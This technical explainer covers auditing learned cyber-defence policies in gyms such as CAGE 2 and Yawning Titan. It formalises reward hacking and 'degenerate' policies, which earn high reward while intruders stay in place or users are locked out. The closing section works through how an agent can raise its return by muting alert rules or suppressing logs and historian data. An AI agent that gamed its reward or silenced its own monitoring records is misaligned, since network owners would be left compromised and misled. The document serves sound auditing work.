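# Auditing learned cyber-defence policies: checking high reward against the true state of the network

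## Learned cyber-defence, its rewards and its records

Autonomous cyber defence uses software agents to respond to attacks on a computer network without a person choosing each action. Researchers build many of these agents by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually learns to prefer the actions that bring higher rewards. The reward stands in for what the network's owner wants, which is roughly to keep intruders out and services running.

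A defence agent may receive a high reward while intruders remain undisturbed on the network, either because the reward does not account for them or because the alerts and logs used to calculate it have stopped arriving. Auditing a learned defence policy means checking for this by comparing the reward with the true state of the network, the agent's actions, and records the agent could not change.

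### How an agent learns to defend a network

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) describe the usual set-up in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, drawing on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. A blue agent defends the network and a red agent attacks it, usually by a fixed strategy. Some simulations also include green agents, which play ordinary users and whose harmless traffic makes an attack harder to pick out. Without green agents, a blue agent can learn to keep attackers out by disrupting everybody's work, and the simulation doesn't record the damage.

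Time runs in steps. At each step the blue agent receives an observation, picks one action from a fixed menu and gets a reward. A run of steps, often 100, makes an episode, after which the simulator resets the network. The rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes is its policy (in practice a neural network), and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. During training, the quantity to maximise is usually a discounted version of that sum,

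$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1},$$

where $r$ is the reward at each later step and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence*, set $\gamma$ to 0.99 in their main experiments, so that a reward 100 steps further off carries about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Their main training algorithm, and one of the commonest in the field, is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It shifts the neural network towards actions that turned out better than the policy's average, and it limits the size of each shift so that one lucky episode does not overturn what came before.

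This procedure optimises return without any reference to security. If two policies earn the same return, training doesn't favour either, even if only one keeps the attacker out.

The blue agent also has to act on partial information, because attackers hide and the full state of a network is far too large to feed to any algorithm (Hicks and colleagues point out that one workstation's disk may hold a terabyte). Instead, the agent gets a short list of numbers summarising the evidence about each machine. According to *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022), that evidence typically consists of alerts from intrusion detectors, which sometimes flag harmless activity (false positives) and sometimes miss the attacker (false negatives). Formally, this kind of task is a partially observable Markov decision process.

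The menu of actions is short:

- *Monitor* sweeps the whole network for signs of malicious activity.
- *Analyse* examines one host (one machine on the network) closely.
- *Remove* gets rid of known malicious processes on a host.
- *Restore* returns the host to a known good state. This is the more thorough remedy and the more disruptive one.
- *Decoy* sets up a fake service to delay and expose the attacker. In the simulation that Claypoole and colleagues (2025) studied in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would directly have given the attacker privileged access.
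- *Isolate* cuts a host off from the rest of the network. The attacker can't move on from there, but the host can't do its job either.

### Yawning Titan and CAGE 2

A cyber gym is a simulated or emulated network in which researchers train and test defence agents. Two gyms recur in the work on rewards, and they differ in how closely they resemble a real network.

Yawning Titan is the simpler one, an abstract and freely configurable simulator that Andrew, Spillard and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation*. It represents the network as a graph, with nodes for machines and lines for the connections between them. All nodes are of one type, and each has a level of vulnerability and is either compromised or not. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) lists removing the attacker from a node, adding deceptive nodes and isolating nodes among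 the defender's options. Vyas, Hannay and colleagues (2023), in the review *Automated Cyber Defence*, objected that such actions do not correspond to realistic ones. That is fair, but the abstraction also makes the gym useful for controlled experiments. Bates and colleagues, for example, could arrange their nodes in a line and vary only the size of the network, from 2 nodes to 50.

The default reward in Yawning Titan penalises both actions and network states. In the part that Bates and colleagues tabulate, the penalty is 1 for restoring a node, 10 for isolating one, and 8 for adding a deceptive node, while doing nothing adds 0.5 to the reward. Each compromised node carries a penalty of 1, but only once the attacker holds more than 30% of the network. Bates and colleagues call the values arbitrary and found no clear justification for their sizes.

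The second gym comes from a competition. The Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE) is a series of public challenges from The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence-research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* dates the first challenge to August 2021. CAGE 2 opened on 1 April 2022, according to Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, and has become a standard benchmark. All the challenges run on a simulator called CybORG.

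CAGE 2 models the office and production network of a factory, with 13 hosts in three subnets. The user subnet has five ordinary hosts. The enterprise subnet has three servers and the defender's own machine. The operational subnet has three hosts and the operational server, on which production depends. Firewalls separate the subnets, so an attacker has to go through the enterprise machines to reach the operational server.

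Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), some of whom helped create the simulator, describe its rules in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*. The red agent starts every episode with a foothold on one user host, User0, and the blue agent cannot dislodge it from there. To take over another machine, the red agent discovers the machine, then its services, exploits a vulnerability in one of them, and escalates to administrator ("root") access. On the operational server, it has one more action, *Impact*, which disrupts production. The blue agent's *remove* action works only before the red agent has root access, while *restore* also works afterwards.

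Two scripted attackers damage the network. B-line is given the network layout and takes the shortest path to the operational server. Meander is not given the layout and tries to take over every host in a subnet before moving on. A third attacker, Sleep, does nothing and is included to test whether a defender can recognise that no threat is present.

The blue agent's observation is 52 bits long, with four bits for each host. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* that two of the four bits describe activity on the host and two describe the attacker's level of access. The agent has 145 possible actions. Two of these, sleep and monitor, need no target. The other 143 each apply one of eleven operations (analyse, remove, restore and eight kinds of decoy) to one of the 13 hosts.

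The reward, at every step, is

$$R=-0.1\,(h-1)-s-b-10\,i.$$

Here $h$ and $s$ are the numbers of ordinary hosts and servers on which the attacker has root access. $b$ is 1 if the blue agent used *restore* in that step, and $i$ is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server; otherwise each is 0. Subtracting 1 from $h$ excludes User0, which the defender can do nothing about. In each step, the defender therefore loses 0.1 for every other ordinary host on which the attacker has root access, 1 for every such server, 1 for using *restore*, and 10 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. The best possible return is zero.

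Suppose the attacker has root on User0, one other user host and one enterprise server. If the blue agent only monitors, it loses 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 points in that step. If it restores the server instead, and the restore takes effect before the simulator calculates the reward, it still loses 1.1 points, because the penalty for restoring equals the penalty it avoids. After that it loses only 0.1 points per step, provided the attacker doesn't return. In the organisers' figures, which Wolk and colleagues reproduce, a defender that never acts scores about −1,134 over 100 steps against B-line, and a basic PPO agent scores about −30.

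Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, found that only certain types of exploit in CAGE 2 reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host, and that on some hosts the blue agent's observations often missed the attacker. They published a corrected CybORG together with MiniCAGE, a rewrite of CAGE 2 that runs up to about 1,000 times faster when many copies run in parallel. To check that the rewrite behaved like the original, they ran six pairings of attacker and defender in both, for 500 episodes each, and the rewards agreed almost perfectly. MiniCAGE simplifies the decoys by merging them into a single action per host, which deploys the strongest decoy by default.

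### Alerts, logs and historians

A simulator keeps a list of compromised hosts. The owner of a real network has no such list and has to infer the state of the machines from records.

A log is a running list of events that a program or operating system records about its own activity, such as a user logging in, a process starting or a service stopping. Firewalls and other network devices also write logs. Most entries are of no interest when they are written. In a well-run organisation, a forwarding program on each machine copies them to a central server, where detection software searches them and investigators consult them after an incident.

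An alert is a judgement about events. Antivirus software, an intrusion detection system or a rule on the central log server raises one when an event matches a pattern that its makers associate with attack. An attack produces an alert only if the sensor is running, the log line arrives and the rule matches. Security analysts read the alerts and decide which deserve a response. Increasingly, other programs read them too, and may respond by themselves.

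In an industrial plant, a historian is a server that stores time-stamped measurements of the physical process, such as temperatures, pressures, flow rates and valve positions. The values pass from sensors through the controllers that run the machinery, then over the plant network to the historian. Operators use these records to follow trends, engineers to find out why a batch failed, and managers or regulators to check that the plant stayed within its limits. Many historians save space by storing a new value only when the reading has moved by more than a set margin, so a flat line in the archive may mean that the process was steady, that a sensor froze or that the feed stopped.

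All of these records are vulnerable to tampering, because a machine's log is usually first written on that machine, and anyone with administrator rights there can generally stop the logging service or change what is stored locally. Intruders have long exploited this. A defence agent often needs the same rights, since it cannot kill processes or restore hosts without them.

### From the true state to the reward

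The true state of a network is which hosts are actually compromised, which services are running, and which sensors and loggers work. The records reflect that state, with gaps and errors. The agent's observation is a selection from the records, encoded as numbers. A program computes the reward from the true state, the records or the observation, and the choice matters a good deal.

Write $s$ for the true state, $D(s)$ for the records that this state produces, and $a$ for the agent's action. A designer can then define the reward in either of two ways:

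$$r=R(s,a)\qquad\text{or}\qquad r=R(D(s),a).$$

Most gyms compute the reward from the true state of the simulated network. In CAGE 2, the penalty for a compromised server applies whether or not any detector has noticed the attacker, because the simulator reads the attacker's access from its own memory. Some gyms also take the agent's observations from the true state instead of from the records. In the experiments of Bates and colleagues, for example, Yawning Titan gives the agent the compromise status of every node directly. Hicks and colleagues' workshop participants called such observations "magic", since no monitoring tool could reliably supply them, and recommended building observations from the tools, logs and alerts that a real defender would have.

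The first formula usually can't be computed on a live network. Bates and colleagues say that the compromise counts they use for evaluation are unavailable in production, because visibility is partial and the attacker interferes. An agent whose policy is already fixed can act without a reward. But anyone who wants to continue training it on the live network, or to measure how well it is doing, has to compute a reward from records.

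However, the loggers are part of $s$, so an action can change $D(s)$ by removing the attacker or by breaking a logger.

In a hypothetical version of the earlier example, a live network uses the CAGE 2 formula but counts a machine as compromised only while there is an active alert for it. The attacker again has root access on User0, another user host and an enterprise server. With every detector working, the penalty is 1.1 per step, the same as in the gym. If the logging service on the server stops, the alert lapses and the penalty falls to 0.1 per step, though the attacker still has the same access. Restoring the server also lowers the penalty to 0.1 per step, but the restore itself incurs a penalty of 1. Stopping the logging service therefore leads to a smaller total penalty than restoring the server, unless stopping it is also penalised.

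A reward computed from the true state closes off this route, but it still counts only part of that state. The CAGE 2 formula gives no penalty when an attacker has ordinary access to a machine, only when the attacker has root access, and the faults that Emerson and colleagues found show that the code may not count everything in the formula. Kiely and colleagues wrote that an agent with consistently higher reward than its rivals has learnt a more effective policy. That inference holds only to the extent that the reward counts what the defender cares about and, where the reward is computed from records, that the records match the true state.

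### How close these agents are to real use

Most published results still come from simulators because an agent that learns by trial and error is too risky to train on a production network, and emulation, which runs real software on virtual machines, is slow. Wolk and colleagues cite a project in which one episode on a small virtual network took 20 to 30 minutes. At that pace, a million episodes run one after another would take at least 38 years.

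In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed the field jointly with the Alan Turing Institute in London. The study drew on the literature and 23 interviews, and found no autonomous cyber-defence system in operational use. Its requirements for a trustworthy system included logging and archiving the agents' decisions, and the reasons for them, so that people could review them later.

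There has been some progress since, mostly on test networks. Hicks and colleagues describe a programme of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that developed a series of increasingly realistic environments, from Yawning Titan to PalisAIDE, which runs on virtual machines and physical hardware. One aim was to train an agent in a mid-level simulator, PrimAITE, and move it to PalisAIDE. They relay a report that this had some success after considerable engineering effort. CAGE offers no comparable series to the public. Its designers described an emulator to go with the simulator, but *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) reports that they released only the simulator and have confirmed that work on the emulator has ended.

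As of 2026, the published evidence supports trials on representative equipment rather than routine use. Bates and colleagues took all their measurements in Yawning Titan and MiniCAGE. They plan future work to check their conclusions in environments where attackers adapt and do not take turns with the defender.

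## When a high-reward policy is not defending the network

Anyone who claims that a policy earns a high reward without defending the network needs to define defence separately from the reward. Hicks and colleagues describe the goal as minimising the disruption attackers cause while keeping normal operations going for everyone else. The definition needs both parts because an agent can often achieve one easily by giving up the other.

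### Defining a degenerate policy

Let $u(s)$ be a score for how well the network is doing when its true state is $s$. The owner might subtract one point for each compromised host, for instance, and two for each service that users cannot reach. This score stays separate from the training reward. For a policy $\pi$ and an episode of $T$ steps, write

$$V_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],\qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(s_t)\Big],$$

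where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over many episodes in which $\pi$ chooses the actions. $V_R(\pi)$ is the expected return under the reward $R$, and $J(\pi)$ is the policy's value on the defensive objective. The policy $\pi$ is degenerate relative to a reference policy $\pi_0$ if

$$V_R(\pi)\ \ge\ V_R(\pi_0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi)\ <\ J(\pi_0)-\delta.$$

The margin $\delta$ is fixed in advance at zero or a small positive number, so that chance differences between episodes don't count. A degenerate policy collects at least as much reward as the reference policy but leaves the network in a clearly worse state.

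The definition needs a reference policy because "high" and "low" mean little on their own. Losing three hosts out of ten is bad against a clumsy attacker but may be good against one who would otherwise take all ten. A sensible reference is something the owner could run instead, such as a script that restores every host as soon as an attacker takes it, or the security team's existing procedure. An agent that does nothing is a weak reference because comparing against it catches only policies that do more harm than leaving the network alone.

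Whether a policy is degenerate also depends on $u$. Two people who weigh outages differently can disagree about this because they want different things from the network, and examining the return won't resolve their disagreement.

### Incompetence, trade-offs and simulator bugs

An incompetent policy also leaves the network in a bad state, but its return is low too, so the problem is visible without checking the true state. In *Defending the unknown*, Acuto, Maskell and D. (2023) trained PPO agents in Yawning Titan that finished training on a 100-node network with scores between −100 and −120. When the researchers evaluated such agents on 100 nodes, the mean reward fell to about −2,000, which was enough to show that something had gone wrong, whatever the cause. More training may fix incompetence, but it can make a degenerate policy better at what it already does.

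A trade-off is defensible if the network's owner has agreed to what it gives up. In CAGE 2, the defender loses 0.1 points for each step that the attacker controls an ordinary host, and 1 point for restoring it. Restoring the host therefore raises the return only if more than ten steps remain, assuming the attacker does nothing further with it. A policy that stops restoring ordinary hosts around step 90 of a 100-step episode is maximising its return. If the owner agrees that one restore is as disruptive as ten steps of a compromised host, leaving a host compromised for a few steps is a fair choice. The timing is harder to defend, because compromises on a real network still matter after step 100.

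Bates and colleagues found a less artificial case in MiniCAGE. Agents they trained on one very simple reward let the attacker disrupt the operational server more often than agents trained on the standard reward did, but let it take over far fewer enterprise machines. Which policy is better depends on how much a disruption costs the factory, so an owner who has never estimated that cost can't call either policy degenerate.

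Overfitting to a simulator defect is harder to tell from degeneracy, because both produce an excellent return. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) lists two bugs in CAGE 2 that the maintainers fixed in August 2022, after the competition had closed on 18 July. One made an exploit fail on two of the user hosts. The other made the defender's first observation show that the attacker had already scanned every host. The winning agent, which combined PPO with a greedy rule for placing decoys, had scored best on the unrepaired version. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks retrained it on the repaired version before using it as their baseline.

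Suppose an agent learns from the failing exploit that it can neglect those two hosts. In the faulty simulator this is correct, because the exploit fails and the hosts stay clean, so both the agent's return and $J$ are high. On a network where the exploit works, the neglected hosts could be compromised. An audit against the simulator's own true state would miss this flaw, which would only show up in a repaired simulator or on real machines.

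A bug in the reward code would have a different effect. If the code failed to apply the penalty when the attacker took a host with one particular exploit, the attacker would still hold the host and the simulator would still list it as compromised. Only the reward would be wrong. A policy that neglected such hosts would be degenerate under the definition above, and a comparison with the true state would catch the policy before anyone had found the bug.

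Emerson and colleagues also repaired several software bugs in the CAGE 2 simulator. Their paper and the one by Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks show that the bugs existed and that people trained and ranked agents with some of them in place, but neither shows that an agent learnt to exploit a bug. It is still reasonable to worry that agents could. Hicks and colleagues warn that low-fidelity simulators carry a significant risk of such artefacts, and that an agent which learns from them may do very well in the simulator but behave poorly and unpredictably elsewhere.

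### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Researchers outside cyber defence usually call this problem reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave it a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They start from two reward functions, a proxy that drives the training and a true objective, together with a set of policies. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

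$$V_R(\pi)<V_R(\pi')\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi)>J(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the objective.

Degeneracy is a property of a single policy, whereas hackability is a property of two reward functions and a set of policies. If a degenerate policy's return is strictly higher than the reference policy's, the pair of reward functions is hackable. If the two returns are equal, the policy is still degenerate but does not count as a hack in Skalse and Howe's sense. The definition here includes ties because training does not select against them, and an equal return does not make intrusions any less harmful to the network's owner.

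Their main theorem shows that if the set contains every policy, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the objective does. The exceptions are trivial cases in which one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. The theorem holds because each policy visits states and takes actions with certain frequencies, and both the proxy and the objective are weighted sums of those frequencies (in the theorem, with later steps discounted). Small changes to a randomised policy can shift the frequencies in any feasible direction, so unless the two sets of weights give the same ranking, some shift raises one sum and lowers the other.

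The result is milder for a finite set of policies, where useful unhackable proxies can exist. Return might correctly rank five fixed playbooks, for example, but training a neural network over millions of steps selects a policy from a much larger set.

The theorem guarantees that a harmful exchange exists, but it sets no minimum on the harm and does not guarantee that training will find the exchange. Those are empirical questions, similar to the ones behind Goodhart's law, which is usually quoted as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

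In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues optimised a proxy reward with increasing strength in small abstract tasks, such as grid worlds, and tracked the true reward. In some tasks, but by no means all, the true reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy kept rising. Their explanation uses the same geometry. The achievable frequencies form a many-sided solid, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in it. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than a right angle apart, a policy that starts in the interior improves on both as it moves in the proxy's direction. Eventually it reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

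In network defence, the agent would learn early in training to restore machines that attackers have taken, so return and $J$ would rise together. Later, once it has made the obvious gains, further increases in return might come from learning which compromises carry no penalty. This is a conjecture about cyber gyms, since the experiments were on other tasks. If it is right, the version of the agent with the highest return may not be the best one saved during training.

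### Locked accounts and isolated hosts

The clearest example of a degenerate policy is an agent that locks every account on the network because its reward is misaligned. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) use it as an illustration in *SoK*, a survey of methodological pitfalls, and do not claim that anyone has trained such an agent. They add that such misalignment is hard to detect because the rewards look high.

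A simple reward can have this effect. Suppose the defender loses 1 point per step for every account an attacker is using, and there is no penalty for locking accounts. An attacker can't use a locked account, so an agent that locks every account at the first step gets a return of zero, which is the maximum. This policy is optimal under the reward, and a better training algorithm would find it sooner. But it also stops legitimate users from logging in to work, so if $J$ is defined to include legitimate logins, the policy scores far below almost any reference policy.

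Isolating hosts is the network version of the same shortcut, and it can be examined in the published code for Yawning Titan, from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Dstl's own description, *YAWNING TITAN* (2022), mentions no simulated users. Dstl's *yawning titan.envs.specific.nsa node def* documents the default settings of one ready-made environment. Isolating a node deducts 10 points, patching one deducts 5, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the reward depends on the number of uncompromised nodes. A penalty at each step for nodes that remain isolated is switched off by default.

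Two patches reduce the reward as much as one isolation. If a patched node can be compromised again but an isolated node can't, the agent earns more reward by permanently isolating any node that the attacker would otherwise compromise three or more times in 1,000 steps. That node counts as uncompromised for the rest of the episode. An agent that does this across the network ends up with uncompromised machines that can't communicate with one another.

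This policy would also pass a check of the compromise counts, because the counts really are low. The simulator doesn't model users, so comparing the reward with the true state helps only if that state includes a measure of service. The best proxy for lost service available in Yawning Titan is the number of isolated nodes. Turning on the penalty for isolated nodes would add a similar term to the reward.

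### Three intruders for free

A policy can leave unpenalised intruders in place without taking any drastic action. For example, in the terms that Bates and colleagues tabulate from Yawning Titan's default reward, doing nothing adds 0.5, restoring a node subtracts 1, and each compromised node subtracts 1 per step once the attacker holds more than 30% of the network.

Take a network of ten nodes and an episode of 100 steps. The attacker compromises one node at step 1, another at step 11, and so on up to step 91, ten in all. A diligent defender restores each node at once and otherwise does nothing. Its return is

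$$10\times(-1)+90\times 0.5=35.$$

A tolerant defender leaves the first three compromised nodes alone for the whole episode and restores the other seven at once:

$$7\times(-1)+93\times 0.5=39.5.$$

Each intruder left in place replaces a restore with an idle step, which adds 1.5 points to the return. Three of them account for the difference of 4.5. Leaving a fourth would lower the return, because four compromised nodes out of ten exceed the threshold and the defender would then lose 4 points in every step. The tolerant defender gets a higher return even though compromised nodes are present throughout. If $J$ is minus the number of compromised nodes at the end of each step, summed over the episode, the diligent defender scores 0 and the tolerant one scores −(100 + 90 + 80) = −270. The tolerant defender is therefore degenerate when the diligent one is the reference policy.

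The example rests on several assumptions:

- The attacker moves before the defender in each step, which is the standard order in Yawning Titan, and the simulator computes the reward after both have moved. A node restored in the same step therefore never counts towards the threshold.
- The defender sees every compromise, and every restore works.
- "More than 30%" excludes exactly 30%.
- The attacker takes one new node every ten steps whatever it already holds.

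The last assumption helps the tolerant defender most. Each additional node that the attacker takes and the defender then restores turns an idle step into a restore, which lowers the return by 1.5 points. If the three tolerated footholds lead to three additional compromises during the episode, the advantage is gone. In the configuration that Acuto and colleagues used, an infected node had a 15% chance of spreading to connected ones. At anything like that rate per step, three footholds left in place for most of an episode would very probably cause more than three additional compromises, and the diligent defender would also have the higher return. The shortcut gives a higher return against a slow or patient intruder, which is the kind a defender should be most reluctant to ignore.

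The published table is also incomplete, since Bates and colleagues note that the full reward contains further terms. Acuto and colleagues list a reward for removing the attacker from a node, penalties for restoring a node that was already safe or for idling while many nodes are infected, and 100 points gained or lost at the end of the game. They do not give the size of the removal reward, which could determine which defender scores higher. With a bonus of $b$ points per removal, the diligent defender gets $35+10b$ and the tolerant one $39.5+7b$, so any bonus above 1.5 reverses the order. The published table also includes a reward of four times any reduction in a node's vulnerability, which would reverse the order too if restoring a node lowered its vulnerability by more than 0.375.

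The 100 points for finishing the game in Acuto and colleagues' account must come from a particular configuration, because in Dstl's *Source code for yawning_titan.game_modes.components.rewards* the settings for losing and for surviving to the last step both default to zero. A flat bonus for surviving would go to both defenders and leave the comparison unchanged. Another option, off by default, multiplies the bonus by the share of the network the defender controls. With that option on and a bonus of 100, the diligent defender would finish on 135 and the tolerant one, holding seven of ten nodes, on 109.5. Any bonus above 15, scaled this way, would put the diligent defender ahead.

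The result of 35 against 39.5 is correct for the published terms but may be wrong for the complete default reward. It also does not come from a training run. Bates and colleagues replaced these terms with simpler ones for their experiments, so their measurements cannot show whether an agent would discover that three intruders carry no penalty. A designer can still find such a shortcut by hand, by looking for states with no penalty and checking whether staying in them incurs less penalty than leaving.

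### What the return can and cannot certify

The argument that return alone cannot certify a policy has five premises.

1. The return is a sum of rewards. Two episodes with the same rewards have the same return, whatever else happened in them.
2. Some states that differ on the defensive objective produce the same reward. Under the published Yawning Titan terms, a ten-node network with no intruders and one with three intruders are an example.
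3. The agent can end up in those states by using the actions on its menu.
4. Training responds only to return, so it favours the worse of two equally rewarded states if staying there saves the cost of an action.
5. To certify a policy is to rule out an unacceptably low $J$.

A policy with a good $J$ can therefore earn the same return as one with a bad $J$, so the return can't show which kind a policy is. In the ten-node example, a defender that tolerates three intruders and carries out ten restores elsewhere gets 35 points. The diligent defender gets the same score with the same number of restores.

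The third premise is the most open to dispute. A designer can check the second by reading the formula, but whether an agent will ever reach the bad states depends on the attacker, the available actions and the training. If the attacker spreads fast, leaving the three unpenalised intruders in place could reduce the agent's return, even with the same reward. Someone could therefore accept that a reward has blind spots and still argue that they do no harm for a particular network and attacker. That argument needs evidence about states and actions, which the return doesn't contain.

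A low return from a supposedly good policy is a reason to reject it, or at least to investigate. When every term in the reward is a penalty, the return also puts an upper limit on each kind of penalised harm. In CAGE 2, each disruption of the operational server carries a 10-point penalty, so an average return of −30 means that the attacker disrupted it at most three times per episode on average. Likewise, the attacker had root access for an average of at most 30 server-steps (a server-step is one server for one step) and at most 300 host-steps on ordinary hosts other than User0. Those 300 host-steps would still allow an attacker to hold three workstations for an entire 100-step episode. These limits hold if the code applies the formula correctly, but they do not cover anything the formula omits, such as an intruder with ordinary user access.

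Yawning Titan gives a bonus for doing nothing, so points earned by idling can offset points lost through damage. A defender can earn 50 points by idling through a 100-step episode. To interpret a positive total, an auditor needs to know how much of it came from idling.

### Would a better reward be enough?

All the shortcuts above depend on something missing from a reward or badly priced in it, so the natural reply is to write a better one. Up to a point this works. When Bates and colleagues simplified Yawning Titan's reward for their own experiments, they made doing nothing cost 0.1 instead of earning 0.5, lowered the cost of a restore to 0.5, and charged 1 point per step for every compromised node from the first one on. They also tested rewards that depend on compromised nodes alone. Applied to the hypothetical ten-node network, these rewards give the following returns:

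| Reward | Diligent defender | Tolerant defender |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yawning Titan, published terms | 35 | 39.5 |
| Simplified version with action costs | −14 | −282.8 |
| −1 per compromised node | 0 | −270 |
| +1 in steps with no compromised node | 100 | 0 |
| −1 in steps with every node compromised | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four alternative rewards remove the shortcut, separating the two defenders by a wide margin. The reward in the last row does not separate them, and still would not if the attacker held nine nodes out of ten.

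The rewards in the last two rows are sparse, meaning the agent gets a signal only in particular states. The others are dense and adjust the score at almost every step. Bates and colleagues make a strong case for the sparse positive reward, which gives 1 point whenever the network is clean. A dense reward has to weigh unlike things against each other, such as restores and compromised servers, and the designer usually has to guess the weights. Bates and colleagues showed in 2023 that learning in CAGE 2 is sensitive to both the absolute and relative sizes of the penalties, so these guesses affect what the agent learns. With the sparse positive reward, the designer has to guess only what counts as clean, and in the later study it led to fewer compromised nodes than the standard kind of dense reward in both gyms.

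Bates and colleagues limit their recommendation to cases where the agent reaches the rewarded state often enough to learn from it. That happens here partly because every episode begins with a clean or nearly clean network. They warn against sparse penalties like the one in the last row of the table, because the defender receives a signal less often as it improves. They do not claim that sparse rewards are better everywhere.

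Even so, a sparse positive reward has no term for the burden that the agent places on users. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, agents trained on this reward restored a node in all 100 steps. That is an ideal defence in a gym where restoring a node doesn't disrupt users, but on a real network it would mean rebuilding machines all day. In MiniCAGE, agents trained on the equivalent reward restored nodes less often than agents trained on the standard one. Excessive restoring is therefore not inevitable, but the reward does nothing to discourage it. Locking accounts, as in the earlier example, would also earn the full reward.

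The all-or-nothing condition can also remove the incentive to contain an attack. If the agent cannot dislodge the attacker from one node, the reward is zero whether the attacker holds only that node or nine nodes out of ten. The designer of the reward has to anticipate each such case. In CAGE 2, for example, the attacker always keeps its foothold on User0, so Bates and colleagues adapted the condition to let the agent earn the point while the attacker remains in the user subnet.

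There is a known way to add guidance to a reward without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that an extra term is safe in this respect if it has the form

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are successive states and $\Phi$ is any function that gives each state a value. Added up over an episode with discounting, these terms cancel except for the values of the first and last states, so an agent can't accumulate points by lingering somewhere or going round in circles. Yawning Titan's 0.5 for doing nothing isn't of this form, which is why it can add up to 50 points. Bates and colleagues regard it as an open question whether anyone can construct a suitable $\Phi$ for a defender that sees only part of the network. In any case, the theorem only preserves the best policy of the original reward. If that policy is to lock every account, it remains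 the best policy with the extra terms included.

A more radical answer is to use $J$ itself as the reward. This is often possible and sensible in a simulator, and it removes degeneracy because a policy can no longer have a high return and a low $J$. It doesn't guarantee a good policy, though. The reward of −1 per compromised node is very nearly the objective that Bates and colleagues cared about, yet in Yawning Titan, agents trained on it had more compromised nodes on average than agents trained on the sparse positive reward. That is incompetence in the sense used above, and it can be detected from the return alone. Using $J$ as the reward also requires one formula to contain everything the owner wants. If the owner forgot to include users, both the reward and the audit omit them, so comparing the two won't expose the mistake.

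Better rewards reduce the number of shortcuts, so designers should prefer them. But the evidence that one reward is better than another came from measuring the network itself, using a score separate from the rewards being compared. On a live network, the reward has to come from alerts and logs instead, and the agent may be able to switch those off.

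## Suppressing alerts, logs and historian data

An agent whose reward is calculated from records can raise its return by record suppression, which means removing, blocking or falsifying records so that a bad state looks good. An agent can learn to do this without being designed to, because training favours muting an alert over evicting the intruder who triggered it if muting brings more reward.

### When suppression pays

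Three conditions have to hold together:

- The reward depends on the records. In CAGE 2 it doesn't, so an agent there would gain nothing by silencing a detector.
- The agent's actions can change the records. The administrator rights that a defence agent needs usually allow this, whether or not anyone meant them to.
- Changing the records costs less reward than repairing the state. Designers usually price an action by how much it disrupts users, and muting a rule disrupts nobody.

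In this example with invented numbers, an attacker compromises a host at step 1, then compromises it again at steps 11, 21 and so on up to 91 if the defender has cleaned it. The compromised host raises an average of 0.5 alerts per step while its alert rule is active, and there are no false alarms. The defender loses 1 point for each alert, 2 points each time it re-images the host (wipes the disk and reinstalls the operating system), and a one-time 0.1 points for muting the rule. Re-imaging and muting both take effect before the program counts that step's alerts.

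Over 100 steps, a defender that ignores the host loses 50 points to alerts. One that re-images it after every compromise pays for ten re-images and loses 20. One that mutes the rule at step 1 loses 0.1. If the reward instead deducts 1 point for every step in which the host is compromised, the order changes:

| Policy | −1 per alert | −1 per compromised step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mute the rule | −0.1 | −100.1 |
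| Re-image every time | −20 | −20 |
| Ignore the host | −50 | −100 |

The muting policy has the highest return under the alert-based reward but leaves the intruder in place throughout, so it is degenerate relative to the re-imaging policy.

More generally, let an episode last $T$ steps, with a new compromise every $k$ steps, $q$ alerts per step at 1 point each, a re-imaging cost of $c$ and a one-off muting cost of $m$. Muting gives the highest return of the three when

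$$m<\min\left(\frac{cT}{k},\ qT\right).$$

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 20, so a one-off penalty would have to be ten times the penalty for a re-image to deter muting. Deducting more than 0.2 points for each step the rule stays muted would also deter it, but would penalise sensible muting too.

A filter that blocks just over 60% of the alerts is enough for muting to score higher than re-imaging. False alarms widen the gap. If the rule also fires on the clean host once every 20 steps, the re-imaging policy drops to −25 while the muting policy stays at −0.1.

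Muting may also be easier to learn than re-imaging. Muting stops the alert penalty at once, whereas re-imaging loses 2 points immediately and prevents an expected loss of 5 over the next ten steps. An algorithm that explores by trial and error therefore gets a clearer signal from muting. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, and a training run could contradict it.

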